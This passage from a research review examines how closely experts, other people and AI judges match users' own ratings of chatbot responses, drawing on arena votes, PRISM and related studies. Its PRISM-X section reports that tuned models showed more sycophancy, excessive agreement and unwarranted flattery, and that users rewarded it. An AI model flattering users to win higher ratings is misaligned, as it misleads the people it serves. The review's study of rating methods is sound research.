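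Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters' mistakes, such as overlooking factual errors. They attribute disagreement between experts to prompts that have no single right answer. Experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama in 87% and 89% of battles, while voters preferred it in 81%. This fits the idea that voters made more mistakes, since random mistakes would pull a win rate toward 50%. However, only the experts were told to check facts, so the two groups may have been applying different criteria.

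VisionArena gives a better estimate of the gap because its battles covered many pairings instead of two lopsided ones. Three PhD students each judged the same 100 battles. With ties excluded, they agreed with the voters 72% of the time and with one another 77% of the time. Counting ties as a verdict lowers the figures to 56% and 59%. Under the shared-answer model, the rates without ties imply that a student picked the better response about 87% of the time and a voter about 80%.

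So the voters' error rate would be 20% and the experts' 13%, but this difference is uncertain. An agreement rate of 72% on 100 battles has a margin of error of about nine points either way, so a gap of five points could easily have arisen by chance.

Chou and colleagues also ranked the 17 models using experts' labels on 516 battles. The resulting scores had a correlation of 0.88 with the voters' scores. Each model appeared in only about 60 of these battles, so noise in the experts' scores is probably part of why the correlation was below 1.

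### Paid voters and browser agents

*BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of AI agents that carry out tasks in a web browser. The researchers paid 98 people about $8 an hour to submit tasks, watch two agents attempt them and vote. Their votes are first-party ratings because they wrote the prompts themselves. But they had to come up with tasks that fitted the study's rules, and probably few of them needed the result.

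The researchers then showed 25 of the tasks to new annotators, who took 57 seconds on average to choose an agent or call a tie. The annotators' majority verdict matched the original vote on 63.2% of tasks, and individual annotators agreed with one another 57.6% of the time. Without ties, these figures rose to 100% and 83%. Anupam and colleagues conclude that people seldom disagreed about which agent was better, and differed mainly in how large a gap they needed to see before naming a winner.

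That is plausible, but the sample has only 25 tasks. The 63.2% figure probably leaves out six of them, since it matches 12 out of 19 but no whole number out of 25. The perfect agreement without ties would then rest on at most 19 tasks. Comparing 63.2% with 57.6% also favors the voters, because the 63.2% uses a majority of annotators and the 57.6% uses individuals.

Anupam and colleagues compared two AI judges with new annotators on 19 tasks. GPT-4o matched the original vote 68% of the time, one task more than the annotators' majority did, and o4-mini matched it 58% of the time, one task fewer. The paper reports a sizable gap between people and AI judges, but these figures don't support that for both judges. GPT-4o matched the vote 79% of the time when it read only the written record of the agents' steps and did not see the animation of their screens.

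### Five AI judges and 4,000 votes

AI judges make much larger comparisons affordable. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges evaluate 4,000 arena battles for about $157. Han and Kim preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before requesting the verdicts they would analyze.

The battles came from the same 2025 votes that LMArena describes. Han and Kim kept only single-prompt conversations in which the voter had chosen one of the responses. The battles covered 33 pairings of nine AI models. The judges were three Claude models from Anthropic, GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from Google. Han and Kim showed each judge every battle twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the judge did not pick the same response both times.

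They tested the common belief that AI judges disagree with people on many single items but still rank systems in much the same order. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They predicted a median kappa below 0.6 and a median tau above 0.8.

| Judge | Kappa with voters | Estimated agreement when the judge picked a side | Kendall's tau with voters' ranking |
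|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 63% | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 64% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 69% | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 54% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 70% | 0.89 |

The median kappa was 0.22, as low as predicted, but the median tau was only 0.67. The two best judges reversed 2 of the 36 possible pairs of models in the voters' ranking, while GPT-6 Luna reversed 15. Results for English and non-English prompts were similar. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.78, lower than that of either of the two best judges.

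Han and Kim's kappas slightly understate the judges' agreement with voters, because the sample excluded voters' ties but kept judges' ties. Judges' ties made up 12% to 22% of the verdicts, and each counted as a disagreement. To correct for this, the middle column of the table estimates how often each judge agreed with voters in the battles where the judge chose a response. The estimates are based on each judge's kappa and tie rate, and assume that voters chose the left and right responses about equally often.

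On this measure, the best AI judges, at about 70%, come close to the 72% that human experts reached in VisionArena. The raw rates of 73% to 83% in the 2024 Chatbot Arena check are higher mostly because GPT-4-Turbo won so often. After correction for chance, the experts in that check agreed with voters no more than good AI judges do. The studies used different battles, so they can't establish whether people or AI models are better stand-ins for voters, but they do show that human judges also have low agreement with voters.

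The more expensive Claude judges agreed with voters less than the cheap one did. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than voters do, though they did not test this. The result for GPT-6 Luna needs particular caution because the model ran with reasoning turned off.

### Does a second judge help?

Researchers without human votes often check one AI judge's conclusion against that of a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this method on the 23 pairings in which voters had a statistically significant favorite, using the cheapest judge from each company.

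Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favorite in 22 of the 23 pairings. They made the same mistake in the remaining one, so comparing them would not have exposed it. Luna reached a significant conclusion in only 14 pairings and was right in 7. Requiring a second judge to confirm Luna's conclusions removed most of the wrong ones, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairings. Requiring agreement therefore helped with a bad judge but did not improve on a good one, and someone without any votes would not know which judge was bad.

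Collecting more verdicts helps only if the judge already tends to agree with the voters. Han and Kim measured how many battles a judge needs to reliably identify the voters' favorite. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed just 25 in 22 of the 23 pairings. The votes needed 50 or more in eight pairings, so a single vote is noisier than a single verdict from one of these judges. Even with 100 verdicts, Opus, Sonnet and Luna did not reliably identify the voters' favorite in 26% to 70% of pairings. Random errors would tend to average out over that many battles, so noise alone probably doesn't explain these failures.

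Some of the bias depends on which company made the model. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, but the Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 judges ranked it fourth. Luna also scored Anthropic's models far higher than the voters did.

Han and Kim count Google's Flash-Lite among the judges that favor their own company's models, but its scores have another possible explanation. Flash-Lite scored models from Google and OpenAI higher than voters did, and models from Anthropic lower. Haiku did the same, even though Anthropic made it. In the voters' ranking, models from Google and OpenAI filled the top four places and Anthropic's filled the bottom three. A judge with the same preferences as the voters but fewer random errors would also score the top models higher and the bottom models lower than voters did.

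The study has some weaknesses. Han and Kim had registered a sixth judge but dropped it after seeing the results for the Claude judges, for what they describe as a logistical reason. With only nine models, a few swaps in the ranking can change tau a great deal. Every judge's tau was within the range that random disagreements alone could have produced.

### When all the judges oppose the voter

Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 battles. In 15.8% of these, all three disagreed with the voter. If their disagreements with voters had been independent, this would have happened in only 3.5%.

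An AI bias that all three judges share would explain the excess, but so would careless voters. When a voter clicks on the worse response by mistake, every competent judge will disagree with that vote at once. Suppose, as in the shared-answer model, that the voter is right with probability q and the judges with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. The judges then unanimously oppose the voter with probability

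q(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) + (1 − q)p₁p₂p₃

The first term covers battles in which the voter is right and all the judges are wrong, and the second covers those in which only the voter is wrong. With the judges' agreement rates estimated from their kappas and tie rates, the formula gives 15.8% if voters are right about 71% of the time, Luna 60%, Haiku 94% and Flash-Lite 98%.

Voters' errors could therefore explain the whole excess, but only if two cheap AI models are right more often than the PhD students in VisionArena, whose estimated accuracy is 87% under the same kind of calculation. More likely, the judges also share some mistakes or preferences. Han and Kim leave the question open, but they point out that the three judges jointly got only one of the 23 pairings wrong. Because voter noise mostly cancels out within a pairing, this suggests that it contributed substantially.

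*Self-Preference of AI Judges*, published by Arena in September 2026, reports that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. According to Han and Kim, the analysis had twelve AI models judge 1,460 English battles from 2026. The judges agreed with one another far more often than with the voter. Even when all twelve chose the same response, the voter had chosen it only 60.6% of the time.

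A model's preference for its own responses can't explain this last figure, because twelve different judges can't all have written the winning response. They could still all favor a certain style, especially if they were trained on similar data.

### Were the voters just careless?

Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, argue that arenas do little to encourage careful votes. They distinguish apathetic voters, who click more or less at random, from voters who try their best on questions where the choice is bound to be subjective. They also worry about deliberate manipulation, and showed that a program could submit votes to the live site. (They had it vote only for ties, to avoid contaminating the data.)

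Zhao and colleagues tested how much apathetic voting would matter by replacing some of the votes in a public set of 55,000 with random ones and recalculating the leaderboard. With 10% random votes, two of the three models they tracked moved by five places and the third did not move. This shows that some rankings are sensitive to random votes, but Zhao and colleagues say they have no way to estimate what share of voters are actually apathetic.

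Carelessness alone could explain Arena's 60.6% agreement only if 79% of voters picked a side at random, assuming that the twelve judges were right whenever they agreed and that attentive voters always chose the same response as the judges. Random voters would match the judges half the time, so if a share r of voters picked at random, agreement would be 1 − r/2, which is 60.6% when r is 79%.

It is hard to believe that four out of five voters click at random, and Arena's work with reward models is further evidence against it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of votes and reports that it predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than AI judges such as GPT-5. Nobody can predict a random click, so the reward model must have learned something voters have in common that AI judges overlook or weigh differently.

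### Do AI judges share a bias?

A reward model can predict some votes that AI judges cannot. This is the best evidence that the judges share a bias, at least in the sense that their standard differs from the voters'. Han and Kim's results also suggest a shared bias, since all five of their judges scored the models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. Voters ranked these models fifth and sixth of nine, so random voting errors should have had little effect on their scores.

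Other comparisons give some idea of what the different standard might be. In *DSArena* (2026), people and three AI judges compared the work of data-analysis agents in 500 battles. People chose the report with more pages 68.9% of the time, and the judges did so 57.6% of the time on average. People gave more weight than the judges to visual clarity and less to statistical justification. The resulting rankings correlated only weakly to moderately.

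Adding more judges won't remove a bias they share. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which concerns advertising in AI responses, combined the verdicts of eight AI judges by majority vote. The panel matched human labels only about half the time, with ties as a third option. A single small judge trained on human preferences did better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, whose members had no such training, but it shows that the human labels contained a learnable pattern that the panel missed.

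This does not mean the voters' standard is better. A reward model can learn to favor attractive formatting as easily as it can learn what makes an answer useful.

### Did the voter want something different?

Even careful people with the same information often disagree about open-ended questions. Zhao and colleagues asked four committed undergraduates to compare responses to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students had unlimited time and could ask the researchers for clarification, yet their agreement (kappa) ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 across the five aspects they rated, which included reasoning and organization. If arena voters resemble these students, their agreement with outsiders would be low even if nobody voted carelessly.

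Some of this disagreement is about priorities. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven human raters agreed on the better response to subjective prompts 57.6% of the time, but on the responses' attributes 92.8% of the time. AI judges showed a similar pattern. On one request for a home workout, all 19 AI judges found the same response more specific, but only 11 of them preferred it.

These raters were all outsiders, so the results don't directly measure how voters judge. But a voter has more reason than an outsider to prioritize something unusual. The person who asked for the workout knows whether they have ten minutes or an hour, and whether they have a bad knee. An outsider who doesn't know this has to guess what would suit a typical person, and other outsiders will probably guess the same. They could then all agree on a plan that suits most people who might send that prompt, even though it doesn't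 suit the person who sent it.

Arena's reward model can't capture this part of the gap either, because its only inputs are the prompt and the response. Its advantage over AI judges comes from preferences that voters share, and votes that depend on private circumstances are effectively noise in its training data.

### What would a second vote add?

Suppose twelve AI judges prefer response B but the voter chose A. The voter may have clicked carelessly, the judges may share a bias, or the voter may have wanted something the prompt did not mention. The recorded vote is the same in each case, but two additional kinds of rating would help to distinguish these explanations.

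| Why the voter chose A | If the same voter judges the pair again | If other people judge the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Random click | Chooses B about half the time | Mostly choose B |
| AI judges share a bias | Chooses A again | Mostly choose A |
| Voter had an unstated need | Chooses A again | Mostly choose B |

A panel of people can show whether a disagreement comes from the AI judges' bias or from a need the voter didn't state, provided that the panel doesn't share that bias. Researchers also need a repeat vote, though it can't separate these two causes, and ideally the voter's explanation of what they were looking for. If the outsiders changed their minds after reading the explanation, missing context would be the likely cause of the disagreement.

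The public arena data contain almost no repeat votes on the same pair of responses. About 30% of the votes in LMArena's release come from visitors who had already voted in the same session, and one session contains 118 votes. But after each vote the site continues the conversation with a new pair of models, so the visitor never judges the same two responses again. Different visitors also rarely send the same prompt. Han and Kim found only 39 battles with a repeated prompt among the 5,000 they sampled.

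Zhao and colleagues propose looking for apathetic users instead of apathetic votes. Over many battles, a sincere voter should rank the models in roughly the same order as other people do, unlike someone who clicks at random. This method requires a long voting record, but the average user in the 2024 data had cast fewer than three votes. It could also mistake a sincere voter with unusual tastes for an apathetic one.

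For a repeat-vote study, 100 battles would be enough. Researchers could choose battles in which the voter opposed a unanimous panel of judges and ask the voters to compare the same responses again. People who click at random would switch about 50 times, while those with settled preferences might switch only 10 times, a difference far too big to be chance. Researchers would also have to ask whether voters had used the responses in the meantime, since a programmer who has run the code and seen it fail has a good reason to switch.

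## How much of a user's rating is personal to that user?

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to explain inflation and rates the response 60 out of 100. Part of the rating reflects shared quality, which almost anyone would credit, such as whether the explanation is correct. Part reflects stable taste, since this user may dislike bulleted lists whatever the subject. Another part reflects the needs of the occasion, because the user has to explain inflation to a ten-year-old tonight. The rest is noise, such as a few points lost because the user skimmed a paragraph. Written as a sum,

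rating = shared quality + stable taste + needs of the occasion + noise

Researchers can separate the parts of a user's rating by checking which ones recur in other ratings. Other people's ratings of the same response would also reflect the quality that raters agree on. The user's ratings of responses to other prompts would also reflect the user's stable taste. If the user rated the same response again while still needing it, only the noise would change.

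An outsider who reads a prompt and a response can judge the shared quality and any needs the prompt mentions. The size of the other parts of the user's rating determines how much of the gap between users' and outsiders' ratings would remain if every outsider were careful.

### A dataset that records who rated what

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) studied how people differ in what they want from AI. It asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to have six conversations each with AI models: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening prompt, in about 50 words or fewer. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation then continued with the participant's favorite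 model, which gave two responses per turn for the participant to rate. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses.

All of these ratings come from the users themselves, and no outsider rated the same responses. To compare users with outsiders in PRISM, researchers therefore need a stand-in for the outsiders, which can be an AI model or the pooled judgement of the other participants.

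Some participants happened to send nearly identical prompts. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues found that people who sent such similar prompts still differed in their preferences. But at most four of the 21 models answered each opening prompt, so two people with the same prompt would seldom have rated the same set of responses. Some of the differences in preference could come from differences in the responses, and some from noise.

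Among US participants, the most popular model would be the favorite only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. That may be true, but people with identical tastes could produce the same figure, because the best model overall doesn't write the best response to every prompt.

### When noise looks like taste

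Noise can easily make people's tastes seem more different than they are. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 AI models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall ranking was only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, but 0.43 with Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts scores after each matchup. They conclude that a single leaderboard is actively misleading for most users.

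Both figures come from the same votes, so the difference between them can't be due to taste. It probably comes from having too few votes. The users sent an average of 59 different prompts each, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical user's battles. A model that the user would prefer 60% of the time has a 46% chance of winning at most three of six battles. Bradley–Terry estimates are especially unreliable with small samples, because a model that wins every battle has no finite best-fitting strength.

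Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations differed from zero. It would be more useful to compare the correlations with those from simulated users who all have the same taste and vote with ordinary noise, since their individual rankings would also differ a great deal. Users with identical tastes could also have rankings that differ for reasons other than noise, for example if one mostly asks for code and another for poems.

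The researchers also predicted users' rankings from their topics and writing style. Their errors were 35% smaller for Elo, and 12% smaller for Bradley–Terry, than if they had predicted the average ranking for everyone. However, they tested this on just 18 users and chose the design of their prediction models based on results for those same users, so the improvement is probably overstated.

### Does tuning a model to one person help?

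A more direct test for stable taste is to train a model on one person's ratings and see whether that person prefers it. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 PRISM participants who returned in 2025, about two years after their first ratings.

The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They tuned one version on the pooled ratings of all the PRISM participants. They tuned a second on the same ratings, but it also learned a short numerical code for each participant. The code is added to the prompt and shifts the response toward what that participant has preferred before. A third version had no extra tuning, but its instructions included a description of the participant. For some participants, this version used a larger Llama model. The fourth version was the original model.

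Each participant held four rounds of conversations without knowing which model was which. In each round, they wrote a prompt and picked their favorite of the four responses. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them.

| Model | Chosen as best opening response | Rating after the conversation, compared with the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the individual | 31.8% | +5.78 |
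| Tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Original model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description of the participant in the instructions | 17.7% | −3.61 |

Tuning on everyone's ratings provided about three quarters of the improvement. Tuning to the individual added only 1.46 points on a 100-point scale. That gain was statistically significant, but the difference in opening choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. The two tuned models did not differ significantly in how often they ranked first after the conversation.

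Stable taste could still be a substantial part of a rating, because the model had only about six conversations to learn each person's taste from. Kirk and colleagues also point out that pooled tuning can personalize responses indirectly, because people who ask similar things often want similar responses.

Changes in participants' tastes over the two years could also have weakened the individual tuning, although their stated wishes changed little. When they reread their 2023 descriptions of how an AI model should behave, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is weaker evidence about their ratings, since people can keep the same principles and still give high ratings to different things.

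Participants chose the model's responses less often when it had been given a description of them than when it had not, mostly because those responses were shorter. Participants were much more likely to choose longer opening responses. After the researchers adjusted for length, the description no longer had a significant effect on participants' choices.

Participants also tended to give higher ratings to responses that showed sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and unwarranted flattery. An AI model graded the responses' sycophancy from 1 to 10, and the tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others. A one-point increase in sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher, holding length and three other traits constant. If sycophancy caused the higher ratings, it would account for about 1.1 points (0.50 × 2.25), or roughly a fifth of the tuned models' average advantage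 over the original.

The "shared quality" in a rating is shared approval, which can include a liking for flattery. Whether flattery leads users to prefer worse answers is a separate question. Outsiders may also reward flattery, in which case it would not create a gap between their ratings and users' ratings. When GPT-4o played the participants in simulated conversations, it favored sycophantic models about as much as the real participants did.

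### Can an AI model stand in for a participant?

PRISM-X also used GPT-4o as an outsider. Kirk and colleagues gave it a participant's demographic details, the participant's own account of their values and how AI should behave, and the transcripts of the same four conversations. They asked it to rank the conversations as that participant would.

GPT-4o picked the participant's favorite in 40.1% of 1,855 trials, compared with 25% for random guessing. Judging by the odds the paper reports, always picking the most popular of the four models would have been right about a third of the time. GPT-4o therefore did only slightly better than someone who knew just the models' overall popularity would have done.

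By contrast, GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with the participants on average scores. The researchers estimated each model's overall strength from each set of rankings, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99. A correlation that high is easier to reach with only four models. GPT-4o also put the two best models in the wrong order, which reversed the small advantage of tuning to the individual.

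In another version of the test, GPT-4o played the participant from the start, choosing the topics and holding the conversations itself. Its favorite model matched the participant's only 32.3% of the time, but the correlation between overall strengths was still 0.98. Average scores alone would not have shown a developer that the simulated users were such poor substitutes for individual people.

Kirk and colleagues used participants' consistency with themselves as a ceiling. They converted each participant's four ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly. The two rankings had the same favorite 68.8% of the time.

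This ceiling is generous because participants gave the ratings and the ranking in the same sitting, right after the conversations. A passing mood or a misread response would affect both, and people may also try to be consistent. Switching between a slider and a ranking probably causes a few mismatches, but participants who ranked the conversations again a week later would probably have matched their first ranking less often than their ratings did.

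The shared-answer model gives a sense of how much this matters. Suppose a participant has a settled favorite among four conversations, names it with probability s, and otherwise names one of the other three at random. Two independent reports then match with probability

s² + (1 − s)²/3

A match rate of 68.8% means that s is 0.82. To match 40.1% of the participants' reports, GPT-4o must then have identified the settled favorite about 45% of the time. If participants' real consistency over a week were only 50%, that figure would be 51%. So a more realistic ceiling would narrow the gap somewhat, but GPT-4o would still have missed about half of the settled favorites.

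These misses needn't reflect anything personal to the participant, because some were GPT-4o's mistakes. The researchers randomized the order of the transcripts, but GPT-4o ranked the first one best in 33.8% of trials and the last one best in only 15.0%. GPT-4o is also far behind the best models of 2026. To measure how much of a rating is personal, researchers would need to test a better judge with and without the participant's profile, and ideally also have other people read the transcripts.

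### Do users agree with themselves a few days later?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small repeat test with users' own prompts. Participants supplied recent queries from their ChatGPT histories. For each query, they compared two new responses, one from a model with access to personal information about them and one from the same model without that access. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

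| First verdict | Same response preferred three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Under the shared-answer model, a user who made a random mistake on one pair in five would have a match rate of 68%. An outsider who always knew that user's settled preference would agree with their votes 80% of the time. But the test was small, so the 68% has a margin of error of at least 11 points either way. For "slightly better" verdicts, the match rate could easily have been 50%.

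Some of the changes may have been mild, since a switch to "about the same" would count as a mismatch. But the researchers had chosen pairs whose responses differed substantially, which should have made the choices easier to repeat. The participants were also judging answers to old questions, so most of their original needs had probably passed. The test therefore gives some idea of the noise in users' ratings, but little information about how those ratings depend on what users needed when they asked.

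The study also illustrates that knowing facts about people is different from knowing what they want. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the response that drew on their personal information 38.7% of the time and the one without it 41.9% of the time. An AI judge given the same information predicted users' strong preferences with only 59.6% accuracy, about what it would get by always guessing the more common choice.

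A model the researchers trained on other participants' choices did much better, correctly predicting 72.8% of the choices of people it hadn't been trained on. Users repeated their own strong preferences only slightly more often. So although the responses were highly personal, users' reasons for liking or disliking them seem to have had a lot in common. However, the test covered only 291 pairs.

### Stable tastes that barely help prediction

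In PRISM, the pooled judgements of other participants predict a new participant's preferences fairly well. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) trained a reward model on 1,113 participants' preferences and tested it on 278 others. The model ranked 64.0% of response pairs the same way those participants did, compared with 50% for guessing. If PRISM participants were as inconsistent as the ten people in the repeat test, even an outsider who knew their preferences perfectly would match only 80% of their rankings.

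Raj then adjusted the reward model's scores for how each participant used the slider, since some people rate everything high and some spread their ratings more widely than others. The adjustment multiplies each score by one number and adds another, both estimated from the participant's earlier ratings. This reduced the error in predicted ratings by 8.6% but didn't change pairwise accuracy, because stretching and shifting all of a person's scores leaves them in the same order. Part of what is personal in a rating is therefore only how the person uses the slider.

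In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined whether people also differ in what they prefer. They measured 12 features of each response, such as its length and whether it contained a refusal, and estimated how much each feature affected each participant's ratings. They also separated differences that lasted across a participant's conversations from those that appeared in only one.

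Participants did differ in stable ways, especially in their taste for length. On average, a response that was one standard deviation longer got a rating 0.23 standard deviations higher. This effect varied between participants with a standard deviation of 0.17. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about 9% of participants prefer shorter responses, other things being equal. For most features, the effect on ratings varied at least as much between one person's conversations as it did between people.

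Chen and colleagues then tried to predict how participants would rank responses in conversations the prediction model had not seen. Their baseline, a simple model of everyone's pooled ratings, ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly.

| Change to the prediction model | Change in pairwise accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Add the participant's requests in other conversations, such as for shorter answers | +0.13 |
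| Add the participant's past preferences for particular AI models | +0.13 |
| Add the participant's estimated taste for each feature | −0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

The participants had also said in advance how much they valued qualities such as creativity and factual accuracy, but adding these stated priorities did not detectably help either. However, participants who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback tended to reward length less in other conversations, so specific requests were a better guide to their taste for length than general priorities were.

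The personal information helped so little mainly because the median participant had only six conversations. When the researchers split each participant's conversations in half and estimated the person's tastes from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulations showed that real differences in taste of the size they had found would produce correlations about this low.

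A rough calculation suggests what perfect knowledge of these tastes would be worth. The fullest pooled model explains 25.6% of the variation in ratings among responses to the same prompt. Squaring the spread of each of the five most variable tastes and adding the results gives about another 7%. If R² is the share of variation explained and the ratings follow a normal distribution, pairwise accuracy is

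1/2 + arcsin(R)/π

This comes to 66.9% for the pooled model, close to the actual 65.8%, and 69.3% with the five tastes included. Knowing those tastes perfectly might therefore add about two points, which is modest but far more than 0.13. The true gain from these five would be smaller because the features overlap. But people surely have other tastes that the 12 features don't measure, such as preferences about how a response handles politics.

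Better methods might also get more from the same data. In *P-GenRM*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) have a model infer a user's preferences from earlier choices and write scoring criteria based on them. They report an average improvement of 2.31% on tests of personalized reward models, and about 3% more from combining several sets of criteria and using the preferences of similar users. The 2.31% is a gain over earlier methods, so it is hard to compare with the 0.13 points that Chen and colleagues gained by adding personal information to a pooled model.

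### Tastes estimated from arena votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, found that knowing the user could be much more valuable. They used 115,396 English-language Arena battles from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how votes depend on the prompt and on features of the responses, such as length, formatting and accuracy as graded by an AI model. They also estimated how much these preferences vary between users. They estimated that 42% of users would prefer a response without a table to an otherwise identical one with a table, and that 9% prefer shorter responses.

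The researchers then simulated 1,000 users and had ten AI models answer 4,916 real prompts. They tested several ways of choosing among the models' responses against always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model for the average user. Choosing the response that would best suit the average user won 54% of the time. Choosing with full knowledge of the user's tastes won 65% of the time, and knowing the user accounted for 69% of the total gain in estimated satisfaction. Learning a user's tastes from 40 simulated votes was enough to win 60% of the time.

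All of these wins are predictions, because Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes. More importantly, their method treats every battle as if it came from a different user. It can still estimate how much tastes vary, because varied tastes make votes harder to predict. Suppose half of users love tables and half hate them. Tables would win about half the time, just as they would if nobody cared. But accuracy and length would predict votes less well when only one response had a table than when neither did.

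A single user who wants a table today and a plain paragraph tomorrow would make votes unpredictable in the same way. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish lasting tastes from preferences that change between battles, and that their results assume the tastes last. If no tastes lasted, knowing the user would add nothing and the win rate would stay at 54%. Unmeasured differences in quality could also look like differences in taste. For instance, users seem to disagree most about links, but the model doesn't distinguish working links from broken ones.

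Repeat votes would help measure how much of a rating is personal, but the public arena data have almost none. The data releases link some battles to the same voter, but Fradkin and colleagues did not use these links.

The contrast with the reanalysis of PRISM is smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues had to infer real people's tastes from about six conversations each, while the simulated users' tastes were fully known and never changed. PRISM's responses were also limited to about 50 words, which left little room for tables or headings that people could disagree about. The Arena responses averaged 800 tokens (word fragments) and contained far more formatting.

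### What could an outsider recover?

A careful outsider can identify most of the shared quality if they have time to check facts. To identify a user's stable taste, they would need a long record of that user's earlier ratings, because demographics and general statements of priorities have proved poor substitutes. In the Arena simulations, where tastes never changed, 40 votes closed only 58% of the gap between knowing the prompt and knowing the user.

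A user's needs on a particular occasion are harder for an outsider to work out, because past ratings don't show them. The outsider has to find them in the conversation or ask the user. In an earlier example, the user who wanted a vegan pasta recipe didn't mention that it should be vegan until after the first response, so an outsider who saw only the first prompt and response could not have known. No outsider can predict the noise in a user's rating, however much they know about the user.

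Nobody can yet say how much of a rating reflects stable taste, the needs of the occasion, or a passing mood. In the Arena votes, stable taste can't be separated from the needs of the occasion. PRISM allows that separation to some extent because it has several conversations from each person. But participants rated each response only once, so their needs can't be separated from their moods. Someone who rewarded length in one conversation and not in the next may have needed more detail the first time or just felt more patient.

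PRISM may also misrepresent the balance in ordinary use. It encouraged people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, on which tastes are especially likely to differ. The participants were paid to think of something to ask, so probably few had an urgent practical need. Someone whose code has just failed has a much more specific need and may care little about style.

To separate all four parts, researchers would need users to repeat their judgements in two ways. First, users would judge the same responses again within an hour or so, while they still needed the answer. These responses would be mixed in with others to make them harder to remember. Most changes over so short a time would be noise. Second, the same users would judge responses to similar prompts over several weeks. A preference that was still there after an hour but didn't carry over to similar prompts would probably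 reflect the needs of the occasion. A preference that lasted for weeks and that other people didn't share would be stable taste.

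## Where is the gap largest?

Outsiders' ratings should differ most from users' ratings when a good answer depends on things only the user knows, such as their work, their mood or what they plan to do next. Several studies support this, but many of them compare outsiders only with other outsiders. Those studies can show where people disagree, but not whether users disagree with outsiders more than outsiders disagree with each other.

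### Personal and expert work

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) studied personalized research reports, which should be hard for outsiders to judge. Its tool, MyScholarQA, reads papers a researcher has picked, writes a profile of that researcher, proposes ways to tailor a report, and writes the report from the scientific literature. In 90-minute interviews, 21 computer scientists tried the tool on their own questions. They judged parts of the profiles, proposals and reports 1,044 times and were satisfied 73% of the time.

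Balepur and colleagues sorted the complaints into types and had four AI judges predict the users' verdicts. The judges had the same papers, proposals and highlighted text as the user, plus six worked examples. The test included two items each user liked for every one they disliked, so always answering "liked" would be right 67% of the time. No judge did significantly better than that on any of the nine common types of complaint.

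This is direct evidence on users and AI outsiders, but the test could only have detected very good judges. Suppose one type of complaint came up 20 times. That gives 60 test items, because each disliked item was matched with two liked ones. If the researchers corrected for 36 tests (four judges on nine complaints), a judge would have had to be right about 85% of the time to count as better than guessing. The task was also harder than judging ordinary output, because one of the two liked items was chosen for its similarity to the disliked one.

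Many of the items also differed from ordinary assistant responses. A profile makes claims about the user, and someone who has read five of a researcher's favorite papers may still not know how much that researcher understands. Users rejected some proposals because they doubted the tool could carry them out. The complaints about the reports are closer to ordinary ratings. Users most often complained that the text was too vague (38%), had the wrong format (25%) or ignored part of their request (23%).

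In an earlier trial by Balepur and colleagues, five users liked personalized and generic proposals at about the same rate, around 60%. AI judges who were shown simulated users' profiles picked the personalized proposals over the generic ones more than 90% of the time. The two tests used different people and questions, so this isn't a paired comparison. Still, it suggests that a judge can recognize that a proposal fits a person's profile without knowing whether the person wants it.

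No human outsiders judged the same items, so another computer scientist might have predicted the verdicts much better than the AI judges did. *SciArena* (2025) would be a good starting point for testing this, because it has collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers who asked their own questions about the literature. Colleagues from the same field could also judge some of those answers.

### Does it help to know the user?

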